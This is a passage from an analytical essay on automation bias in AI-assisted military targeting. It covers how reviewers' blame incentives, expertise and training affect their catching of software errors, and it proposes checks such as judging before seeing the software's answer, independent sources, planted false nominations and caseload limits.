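A reviewer can make a mistake by approving a civilian as a target or by rejecting a real fighter, and armies do not discover or punish the two mistakes equally. If a rejected man later kills a soldier, the log records who overruled the software. If the reviewer approves a civilian, the strike may destroy evidence of the mistake, and the log records that the reviewer agreed with an official system and several colleagues. Mimran also remarks that staff who depart from the system have to explain why, a burden that applies to every rejection, right or wrong.

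A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let W be the blame a reviewer expects for approving a wrong target and M the blame for rejecting a right one, each reduced to allow for the chance that nobody finds out. Let J be the trouble of justifying a rejection. A reviewer who cared only about avoiding blame would reject a nomination when the chance that it was wrong exceeded

(M + J) / (W + M)

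In a unit where wrong strikes seldom come to light, W might be 2, M 1 and J 0.5. The reviewer would then reject only nominations that are more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong. In another unit, where investigators look into most reports of civilian deaths, W might be 20. With M and J unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. If 10 per cent of nominations are wrong and the reviewers cannot tell from the files which ones, the first reviewer will approve every nomination and the second will reject every one. If J is as large as W, the reviewer never rejects anything.

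Neither reviewer has become better at telling right nominations from wrong ones. Fear of blame can therefore look like deference in one unit and algorithm aversion in another. It might also help explain why Israeli personnel were especially wary of the machine's proposals when collateral damage was high, since many civilian deaths are likely to attract scrutiny.

Real reviewers also care about the people they might kill and about their own side's soldiers, and units differ in how they treat objections. J is small where objecting is a normal part of the job, as it apparently was for the military lawyer Cox. But a lower J by itself only makes reviewers more willing to reject. To catch more errors without rejecting more lawful targets, they also need a reason to look for evidence. Being answerable for accuracy seems to have given Skitka's students that reason.

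### Who takes the blame afterwards

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation that built it. So a reviewer could feel little responsibility when approving a strike and still take most of the blame when it goes wrong.

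Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that people blamed a human more than an AI even for the same act, though they also blamed the developers. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, participants in the United States, Japan and Germany judged a military case and held a team of a human and a robot about as responsible as a team of two humans. The public would therefore probably still blame an officer who approved a target that a machine recommended, but investigators and military courts may judge differently.

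Elish's pattern is only partly visible in the cases described so far. Cummings writes that after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the investigation found nothing wrong with the ship's hardware or software. Yet the display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to calculate it from successive altitudes in the middle of a battle. Attributing the mistake to the crew's misreading left out this design choice. But the Navy disciplined nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his time in command.

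The Army board's criticism of one officer after the second Patriot shootdown is closer to what Elish describes, if Hawley is right that the Army's training and automation were at fault. By contrast, blame for the Belgrade embassy bombing, which involved no targeting software, reached well above the person who had made the original mistake. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers.

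Less is known about recent campaigns. If a court or inquiry ever examined a strike that followed a Lavender nomination, it would have to decide how much blame belonged to the analyst who confirmed that the voice was male and how much to the people who decided that this check was enough.

Reviewers' expectations about blame are also unknown, and they affect the check more than what happens afterwards. Choosing between the two predictions would require an experiment that varies how much military reviewers have to answer for and plants wrong nominations among right ones. None of the experiments described here did both.

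## Whether expertise and training protect reviewers

A reviewer who badly wants to get the answer right may still be unable to recognise a wrong nomination. The IDF's reply is that only trained analysts may identify targets, but training can mean several things. An analyst may be skilled at intelligence work such as reading images, intercepts and informants' reports, may have studied how AI works and where it tends to fail, or may have seen this particular software make mistakes. An army that provides one of these kinds of training has not necessarily provided the others.

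### Skill in the work itself

Skill can raise both parts of the catch rate. An analyst who knows the town brings evidence from outside the file, which raises v, the share of errors that the available evidence could expose. An analyst who has read thousands of files is more likely to notice that something does not fit, which raises n.

*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007), a guide for US air-defence commanders, draws on the psychologist Gary Klein to explain how experts make decisions. Experts usually recognise a pattern of cues from earlier cases, recall what they did then, and imagine how the same action would turn out now, rather than listing their options and scoring each one. An experienced analyst who saw a van making deliveries at night might think of a bakery before thinking of a weapons store.

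In medicine, expertise seems to give partial protection. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted it better than their juniors, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

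Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors than inexperienced ones, perhaps because they had spent more hours with automation that worked. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts.

These findings are compatible if expertise helps mainly when the expert examines the evidence. A radiologist has to look at each image to rate it and can compare that reading with the software's. A pilot who expects an alert has less reason to look at the gauge, and knowing how to read it helps only if the pilot looks. Experienced analysts may be better at rejecting a nomination they have studied than at noticing that the software failed to warn them about a family upstairs from the target.

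### Knowledge of AI

The cadet experiment compared people who were already at West Point with people who were not. The researchers did not train anyone, and Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot "definitively prove" that training made the difference. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nonetheless took an optimistic view of the experiment.

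West Point's training may have helped protect its cadets from automation bias. The academy teaches all of them the basics of working with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". However, the cadets' better practice scores, the three-year gap between the surveys, or the academy's selective admissions could also explain the result. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and the more conscientious cadets may have been more likely to volunteer.

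After adjusting for practice scores, the researchers estimate that the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60 per cent lower than the public's, with a plausible range of 19 to 81 per cent. Practice scores therefore do not seem to explain the difference, but they came from only five pictures, and someone who guessed every time would get four or five right about one time in five. Adjusting for such a rough measure probably does not remove all of the difference in skill. The model also cannot separate the effect of the three-year gap from the effect of West Point.

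The same model also weakens the case that AI education protected the cadets. People with a stronger background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice than people with a weaker one, though the index may not have measured the parts of West Point's teaching that matter. Military training in general, or the expectation of commanding soldiers, could also have made cadets more careful. West Point could test its own teaching by giving the task to randomly chosen classes before their AI instruction and to others after it.

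A trial in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions.

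Doctors who received the flawed suggestions scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received correct ones scored 84.9 per cent. The adjusted gap was 14 points. Part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice, since a doctor who rejected every wrong suggestion would still have had to work out those three cases alone. But the researchers planted errors they thought trained doctors should be able to identify, so the advice probably misled some participants. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

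In a follow-up from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases, again with errors in three of the suggestions. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a coloured light that rated each suggestion using three other AI models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Training alone had evidently left room for improvement, though the light may have helped both by giving the doctors new information about each case and by making them more careful.

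### Having seen the software fail

Skitka warned her students that their aid could err, and most still followed its wrong instructions. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, the Berlin psychologists Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing a failure works better than being warned about one. They had 23 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by opening readings of tank levels and gas flows.

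The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should check it. During training, about half the students also faced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm, and learned afterwards whether they had missed either. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it began to make errors.

| The aid's error in the test | Students who made an error, warned only | Students who made an error, had experienced missed alarms |
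|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Experience with missed alarms sharply reduced omission errors, and the students who had only been warned caught up once they had experienced one themselves. This experience did not reduce commission errors. Nearly three-quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair when the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, whichever training they had received.

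The group's companion experiment had the opposite result. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not search more for faults when the aid gave no alert. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the software performs. A reviewer who has missed a mistaken identity may compare faces more carefully afterwards but still accept a three-month-old photograph of the shop as current.

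Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, measured how one wrong diagnosis from an automated aid affects later commission errors. They used the same kind of simulation with 88 students who had all passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid erred at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct diagnoses. Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

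These results qualify Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, since an early failure greatly reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Some of the remaining errors would be hard to prevent through training. Teaching reviewers to open all the evidence would not have helped five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, because they had already opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw.

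Students in the simulation also learned of their mistakes, because a wrong repair left the alarm red. Reviewers may get no such signal and could work for months without noticing a failure in their software. Students' trust in the aid began to recover within an hour or so, although those who had seen it fail kept checking more thoroughly until the session ended. Neither experiment tested anyone weeks later, so it is unclear how long the lesson lasts.

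### Patriot crews after 2003

After the Patriot shootdowns, a US Army board of inquiry called the system "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate because he was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation".

The problem persisted two years later. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, Hawley and Mares watched a unit prepare for a test of upgraded Patriot software that the Army had developed partly in response to the shootdowns. The soldiers completed their training events but did not meet the performance objectives.

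Hawley and Mares blame what they call a crew drill mentality. Drills suit tasks such as setting up the equipment, where the right steps are always the same. Fighting an air battle also requires a crew to notice when the situation on the screen is not what it seems, and practising a fixed routine does not teach that. Even realistic exercises stop working when instructors reuse them, because after about three runs trainees recognise the scenario and play to win it.

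Soldiers also had too little time to train. In the battalion whose programme Hawley and Mares examined, they had to reach the basic crew standard within 180 days of arriving and the highest standard within 270. People who knew the system told the researchers that the basic certificate was really a "learners permit". By comparison, an Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience for full certification, and an American air traffic controller needed 28 to 40 months. Hawley and Mares also cite the psychologist Donald Norman's estimate that reaching the lowest level of expertise in a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, so 270 days is little more than a third of that minimum.

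Turnover makes this worse, because soldiers move on and crews break up before they learn to work together. Hawley and Mares suggest crew coordination training, which aviation uses, as a partial substitute for stable crews. Army research on aircrews found that this training worked about as well as keeping the same people together.

They also argue that automation raises the expertise an operator needs. An army installs the software because it does the job better than people, then keeps a person there to overrule it when it is wrong. That person must recognise the software's few mistakes, which is harder than handling ordinary cases. In targeting, an analyst with little training could safely approve the nine nominations in ten that are right, but may need to be able to build the case for a target from scratch to spot the one that is wrong.

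This reasoning is persuasive, but Hawley and Mares were writing practical guidance and did not measure whether longer training reduces mistaken engagements. The Israeli and American figures compare months of preparation, not errors, and Norman's 5,000 hours is a rule of thumb. Their best evidence is their own observation that a unit could complete its training without becoming competent, even after two fatal accidents had drawn attention to the problem.

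### When reviewers stop finding targets themselves

Patriot crews practised fighting air battles, though badly, while analysts whose software finds the targets may stop practising the search altogether. The battalion's programme described air-battle skills as "highly perishable", and Hawley and Mares advised new soldiers to repeat the basics if more than a month had passed since their initial course.

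*The digital scalpel*, a commentary on AI in surgery, notes that pilots' manual skill declines when they rely heavily on the autopilot, and asks whether surgeons would lose the ability to recognise anatomy if software did it for them. This is an analogy and isn't based on measurements of surgeons or target analysts. Flying by hand is also a different skill from judging whether a man belongs to an armed group.

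In targeting, the more serious loss may be the analyst's sense of what innocent behaviour looks like. An analyst who searches a district by hand sees hundreds of vans, shops and men that turn out to be ordinary, and learns how often ordinary people do suspicious things. A reviewer who has seen only the software's picks has little chance of learning how many ordinary adults in the district fit the same incriminating pattern. Over time, such a reviewer could become very good at recognising what the software looks for without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

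Software could speed up learning by giving analysts far more cases than they would find alone. A reviewer who handles 60 nominations a day would see about 15,000 in a working year. But Hawley and Mares stress that people learn little on the job without specific feedback, so a reviewer who never finds out which nominations were wrong will not get much better at the task.

An army may not notice the loss of manual targeting skill for years, because its first reviewers will have learned to find targets by hand and will use that skill to check the machine's list. Their successors may never learn it, and by then few people may be left to teach them. Hawley and Mares want instructors with recent experience of the job, which an army cannot supply if nobody does the job any more.

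### What protective training would involve

Reviewers would first have to learn to develop targets without the software and pass a test on it. They would then review nominations that included planted mistakes, without being told where. In the Berlin experiments, experience of one type of failure did not carry over to another, so the exercises would need to cover wrong identities, out-of-date data, overly broad categories and missing warnings. An instructor would have to explain each miss straight away and count false rejections as well. Hawley and Mares describe the aim as a fine line between "blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust".

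This would take more than a short course. Suppose trainees saw ten errors of each of the four types, and one file in ten contained an error, as might happen on a real list. They would have to review 400 files, which at half an hour each would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. Instructors could save time by putting errors in half the files, but trainees would then learn to expect errors far more often than they occur at work.

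Even testing a reviewer on ten errors of one type would measure individual skill only roughly. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of such errors in the long run would catch at least eight of ten about one time in six, so an army that set the pass mark at eight would certify some weak reviewers by luck. Regular retesting would reduce that problem and show whether a reviewer's skill was fading.

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. One provision, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It sets no minimum hours and requires no test, so a state could comply with very little training.

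None of the official targeting accounts covered here describes a cell that tests its reviewers with planted errors. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Hawley and Mares called the Patriot battalion's training programme excellent in structure, but warned that competing demands on units could keep soldiers from getting the training it described. The pressure on training would be greater in a targeting cell at the start of a war, when software can multiply nominations within days and the army needs more reviewers than it has had time to train.

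## Changes to the check that could catch more errors

An army with no time to train more reviewers can still change what it asks its current reviewers to do. Most of the changes that researchers and policy writers propose would help reviewers notice errors that are detectable from the file, but requiring separate evidence can reveal errors that are not.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

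Under this procedure, the reviewer opens the file on the shop without the label "weapons store", records what the building seems to be, and only then sees the software's conclusion, so that conclusion cannot shape how the reviewer reads the photographs. Designers call such steps cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people to make them think before deciding. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

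Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals, helped by a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some saw its suggestion and explanation at once. In one forcing design, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they had to click to ask for it.

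When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. People using the forcing designs followed it 48 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

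Across all the questions, users of the forcing designs did about as well as the others (57 per cent right against 56). The published averages imply that they did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67 per cent against 72. If each suggestion were a nomination and 10 per cent were wrong, the forcing designs would cut the share of approved targets that were wrong from about 9.0 to 7.4 per cent.

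The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment cannot show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, notes from a review of other research that too much interruption can overload people and make their work worse. German breast screening provides some real-world support for answering first, as radiologists there found 204 cancers after an alert contradicted a judgement they had already made.

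In targeting, the software has usually chosen which buildings reach the reviewer, so the reviewer knows before opening a file that the software selected that building. An army could hide this by mixing in ordinary buildings from the same district, which would also keep reviewers familiar with what innocent places look like. If staff added one ordinary building for every four nominations and reviewers took ten minutes to form each first view, this would take about 90 hours of work a day at the Iran war's average of about 430 strikes a day, or eight people on 12-hour shifts.

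The procedure fails if reviewers save effort by writing "unclear" every time. It also helps little if the software chose what is in the file, because the reviewer would then base an independent opinion on one-sided evidence.

### Evidence the software did not use

An army could require at least one source that the software did not use and that would probably look different if the nomination were wrong. A recent report from someone who has been inside the shop would meet the second condition, but a photograph of a van outside would not, because vegetable shops have vans too.

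Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and a separate source confirms 80 per cent of the lawful targets and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Reviewers who required that confirmation would approve 720 lawful targets and 20 wrong ones, so 2.7 per cent of approved targets would be wrong. They would also reject 180 lawful targets.

This benefit shrinks quickly if the second source is not independent. If half the confirming reports just repeated the software's conclusion, reviewers would approve 810 lawful targets and 60 wrong ones, so 6.9 per cent of approvals would be wrong. The process would also appear to work better, since more nominations would have a second source. Staff can prevent this only if every report includes the origin of its information.

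These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have tested such a rule in a targeting cell. The support for it comes from cases such as Belgrade, where one officer's memory contradicted every database, and Minab, where business listings showed the school.

The time needed varies greatly. A recent satellite image may take minutes to find, but an informant's report may take days, and a fleeting target will often be gone before either arrives. Newer software may make the rule harder to follow. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a system that combines intercepted communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts before it ranks targets, which leaves few sources unused. An army could withhold one type of source from the software and keep it for the check, though the nominations might then be less accurate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways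 also warn that an enemy may feed the software false sensor data, and it would be harder for an enemy to falsify data from two kinds of source at once.

### Planted false nominations

To keep security officers alert to rare dangers, airports insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray pictures of real luggage, a technique called threat image projection. The fake threats make dangerous items less rare, give officers regular feedback and let airports measure how many they find (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, under EU rules, officers who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

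Officers at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied found 88 per cent of the fakes. The researchers then asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images. The officers judged that 34 per cent either had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for loose items in trays and 8 per cent for bags.

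Officers may learn to spot flawed images without getting better at finding bombs. If the airport's officers found every unrealistic image, they would have found about 82 per cent of the realistic ones, so the flaws may not have inflated their score by much. The study measured how real the images looked but did not test whether practising on them helps officers find real weapons.

Staff in a targeting cell would plant nominations they knew to be wrong, and reviewers would know that some existed but not which. The share of these that reviewers caught would give a direct estimate of their catch rate. Planting one in each shift of 24 files would take up about 4 per cent of a reviewer's time. After 30 shifts, the estimate for a reviewer who caught 60 per cent of the planted errors would be accurate only to within about 18 percentage points, but the overall estimate for a team of 20 would be accurate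 to within about 4.

An officer who misses a fake bomb harms nobody, but a fake nomination that passes the check could lead to a real strike. The safest arrangement would have someone who holds the list of fakes clear every genuine nomination after review. If that system broke down, real targets would be delayed, whereas if staff instead marked the fakes "do not strike", one lost mark could send a fake to the commander. The fake files should also use invented places whose coordinates point to empty ground, so that nobody would be killed if both the review and the clearance failed. Staff must also keep the fakes out of shared databases, where another analyst could mistake one for intelligence.

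Planting errors would still carry some risks. A reviewer who suspects that a file is a test may stop feeling that the decision is about real people. Planted errors would also make errors seem more common, and the research on rare items suggests that reviewers would then reject more nominations, both correct and incorrect. Planted errors for fleeting targets would use up minutes that the crew needs for real ones, so the method suits planned targets.

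### Minimum times and caseloads

Limits on speed are easy to write and enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the policy group that wants certification before the government awards contracts, also proposes a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not cover defences that must react at once. The proposal applies to weapons rather than analysts, and the 20-second check reported from Gaza was four times as long as the minimum.

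A longer minimum time would guarantee only that more time passed, and extra time did not by itself help people reject wrong answers in the Wharton experiments. A delay may be more useful before the advice appears, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, where people had the photograph in front of them for 30 seconds before seeing any advice. If the pause comes after the answer, reviewers may just use it to do something else.

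A limit on cases per reviewer makes a shortage of reviewers visible. If each file takes half an hour, a reviewer can finish 24 in a 12-hour shift, so 430 strikes a day would need at least 18 reviewers, and more if many nominations were rejected. Commanders with too few reviewers must then carry out fewer strikes or openly break the limit. Without a limit, they can keep adding files to the queue and weaken the check without ever deciding to do so.

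According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. As with Maven's capacity figures, a larger team would have more time for each file. But a single commander who must approve every strike would still have only about 86 seconds for each, which is a reason to make sure the earlier checks are good.

Both limits can fail if exceptions become routine. A waiver meant for emergencies may become normal in the first week of a war, when the queue is longest and the reviewers are newest.

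### What refusals can and cannot show

An army that logs refusals might take a low refusal rate as proof that its software is good. Its critics might take the same figure as proof that reviewers approve everything. The rate alone supports neither conclusion, because it combines the software's errors with the reviewers' behaviour. In the earlier notation, the refusal rate is

R = e × c + (1 − e) × r

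The table shows two invented units that each review 1,000 nominations and refuse 28.

| | Wrong nominations | Caught | Lawful targets refused | Total refused | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 20 | 18 | 10 | 28 | 2 |
| Poor software, careless reviewers | 200 | 20 | 8 | 28 | 180 |

In the first unit, 0.2 per cent of the approved targets are wrong, compared with 18.5 per cent in the second. A commander who saw only the refusals could not tell the units apart. A quota for refusals would not help either, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting files at random.

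Planted nominations would separate the two cases. If staff planted some known lawful targets along with the false ones, they could measure both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, and then work out the software's error rate:

e = (R − r) / (c − r)

If analysts reject 2.8 per cent of all nominations and 1 per cent of correct ones, the software's error rate is 2 per cent when they catch 90 per cent of its errors and 20 per cent when they catch 10 per cent. This estimate depends on the planted errors being about as hard to detect as real ones, and it becomes unreliable when analysts reject wrong nominations at close to the rate they reject correct ones.

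The reasons recorded in a log are also useful. If reviewers keep rejecting men who turn out to be police officers, developers can correct the category that included them. According to War on the Rocks, a review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators need a record of the same things when software nominates a target.

If reviewers were asked for a one-line reason for every decision, not only for refusals, refusing would no longer take more work than approving. Writing the reasons would take about 17 hours for 1,000 files if each line took a minute. Reviewers might paste in the same sentence every time, but the repetition would be a warning sign to anyone who read the log.

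### Rules on automation bias

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that only recommends targets. They want the Pentagon to extend it to such software, name one accountable person for each engagement, keep logs that auditors can read, and require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. The Pentagon would need to define "carefully", because otherwise any unit could claim to comply.

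In 2026, Congress considered a House draft of the annual defence bill that would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That wording covers machine nomination. Text from a House Armed Services subcommittee would also set up a programme to report and fix AI incidents.

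The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version in June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that this version would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, a way for operators to intervene, and a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

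Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require records of decisions and target selection for review after an engagement, according to MeriTalk. These records might leave out nominations that analysts rejected, since those do not lead to an engagement. The bill concerns weapons that use AI, so it may not cover software that only nominates targets.

The proposals rely heavily on human judgement, which automation bias can weaken. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* makes this point about three of them. One critic told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined in another bill was a "loophole". Witnesses at a September hearing warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). A requirement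 to measure the catch rate would address these objections more directly than another definition of judgement.

None of these proposals had become law by late October 2026. The House narrowly passed its defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the Iran war, and it had not moved since, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Democrats won both chambers in November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) forecasts that Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate text is largely based, will chair the committee from January 2027. The proposals could therefore return if this Congress does not pass them.

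The non-binding Political Declaration on military AI asks states to reduce automation bias through training. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons included a similar request in its 2025 draft text. In November 2026, states gave the group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks need consensus. Even a binding instrument on autonomous weapons might not cover software that leaves the attack to a person.

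Separate UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026 could go further. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch told states that decision-support systems can weaken the judgement that legal compliance depends on. It fears that civilians will be less protected as states come to accept probabilities in place of legal assessments.

### The cost of a slower check

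Military officials object that delay also kills people. A rocket launcher that escapes during a review may fire on a town an hour later. Greg Ryckman of the US Defense Intelligence Agency says autonomous systems are shrinking the time to process intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data*. Lieutenant General Michelle Schmidt, the Army's intelligence chief, wants her service to see, understand, decide and act faster than any opponent.

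The objection is strong for some targets and weak for others. Let p be the chance that a nomination is wrong, g the chance that an extra check would reveal the error, and q the chance that a real target would escape in the meantime. If H is the harm from a wrong strike and L the harm from an escape, the check prevents more harm than it causes when

p × g × H > (1 − p) × q × L

A depot cannot escape, so almost any useful check on it is worthwhile. If a launcher has a 2 per cent chance of being the wrong target, a 50 per cent chance that the check would reveal the error and a 30 per cent chance of escaping during the check, the check is worthwhile only if a wrong strike is at least about 29 times as harmful as an escape. If a man asleep at home has a 10 per cent chance of being the wrong target, a 50 per cent chance that the check would reveal the error and a 5 per cent chance of escaping,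 the check is worthwhile even if the two harms are equal. The legal rule on doubt applies whatever the calculation shows.

According to the article in War on the Rocks, present review processes cannot keep up with AI-enabled targeting, but armies should redesign oversight instead of giving it up. The article suggests a second AI that continually looks for legal, ethical and strategic reasons against each nomination. This check could be quick, but a second AI using the same data would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

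Armies could also have reviewers spend more time on the nominations most likely to be wrong, much as Swedish breast screening assigned two radiologists only to the riskiest images. Suppose 1,000 nominations contain 100 errors, and a ten-minute check catches half of them. Checking every nomination this way takes 167 hours and misses 50 errors. Now suppose staff can pick out 200 doubtful nominations that contain 84 of the errors. They spend 20 minutes checking each of these against a separate source, which catches 70 per cent of the errors, and five minutes on each of the other 800, which catches 30 per cent. This takes 133 hours and misses about 36 errors.

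The gain depends entirely on the sorting. If the 200 files were no worse than the rest, the same arrangement would let about 62 errors through, more than the uniform check. The software's confidence score is a poor basis for sorting unless someone has tested it. Staff could instead use facts they can confirm, such as the age of the latest image, the number of separate sources, whether only a phone identifies the man, and whether the software is new to the area.

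Staff could also send a random one in 20 of the files that get the quick check through the longer check, which would add ten hours. Those 40 files should contain about one error if the sorting works and about four if it does not. The longer check would miss some of these errors, but staff would probably notice the difference within several batches.
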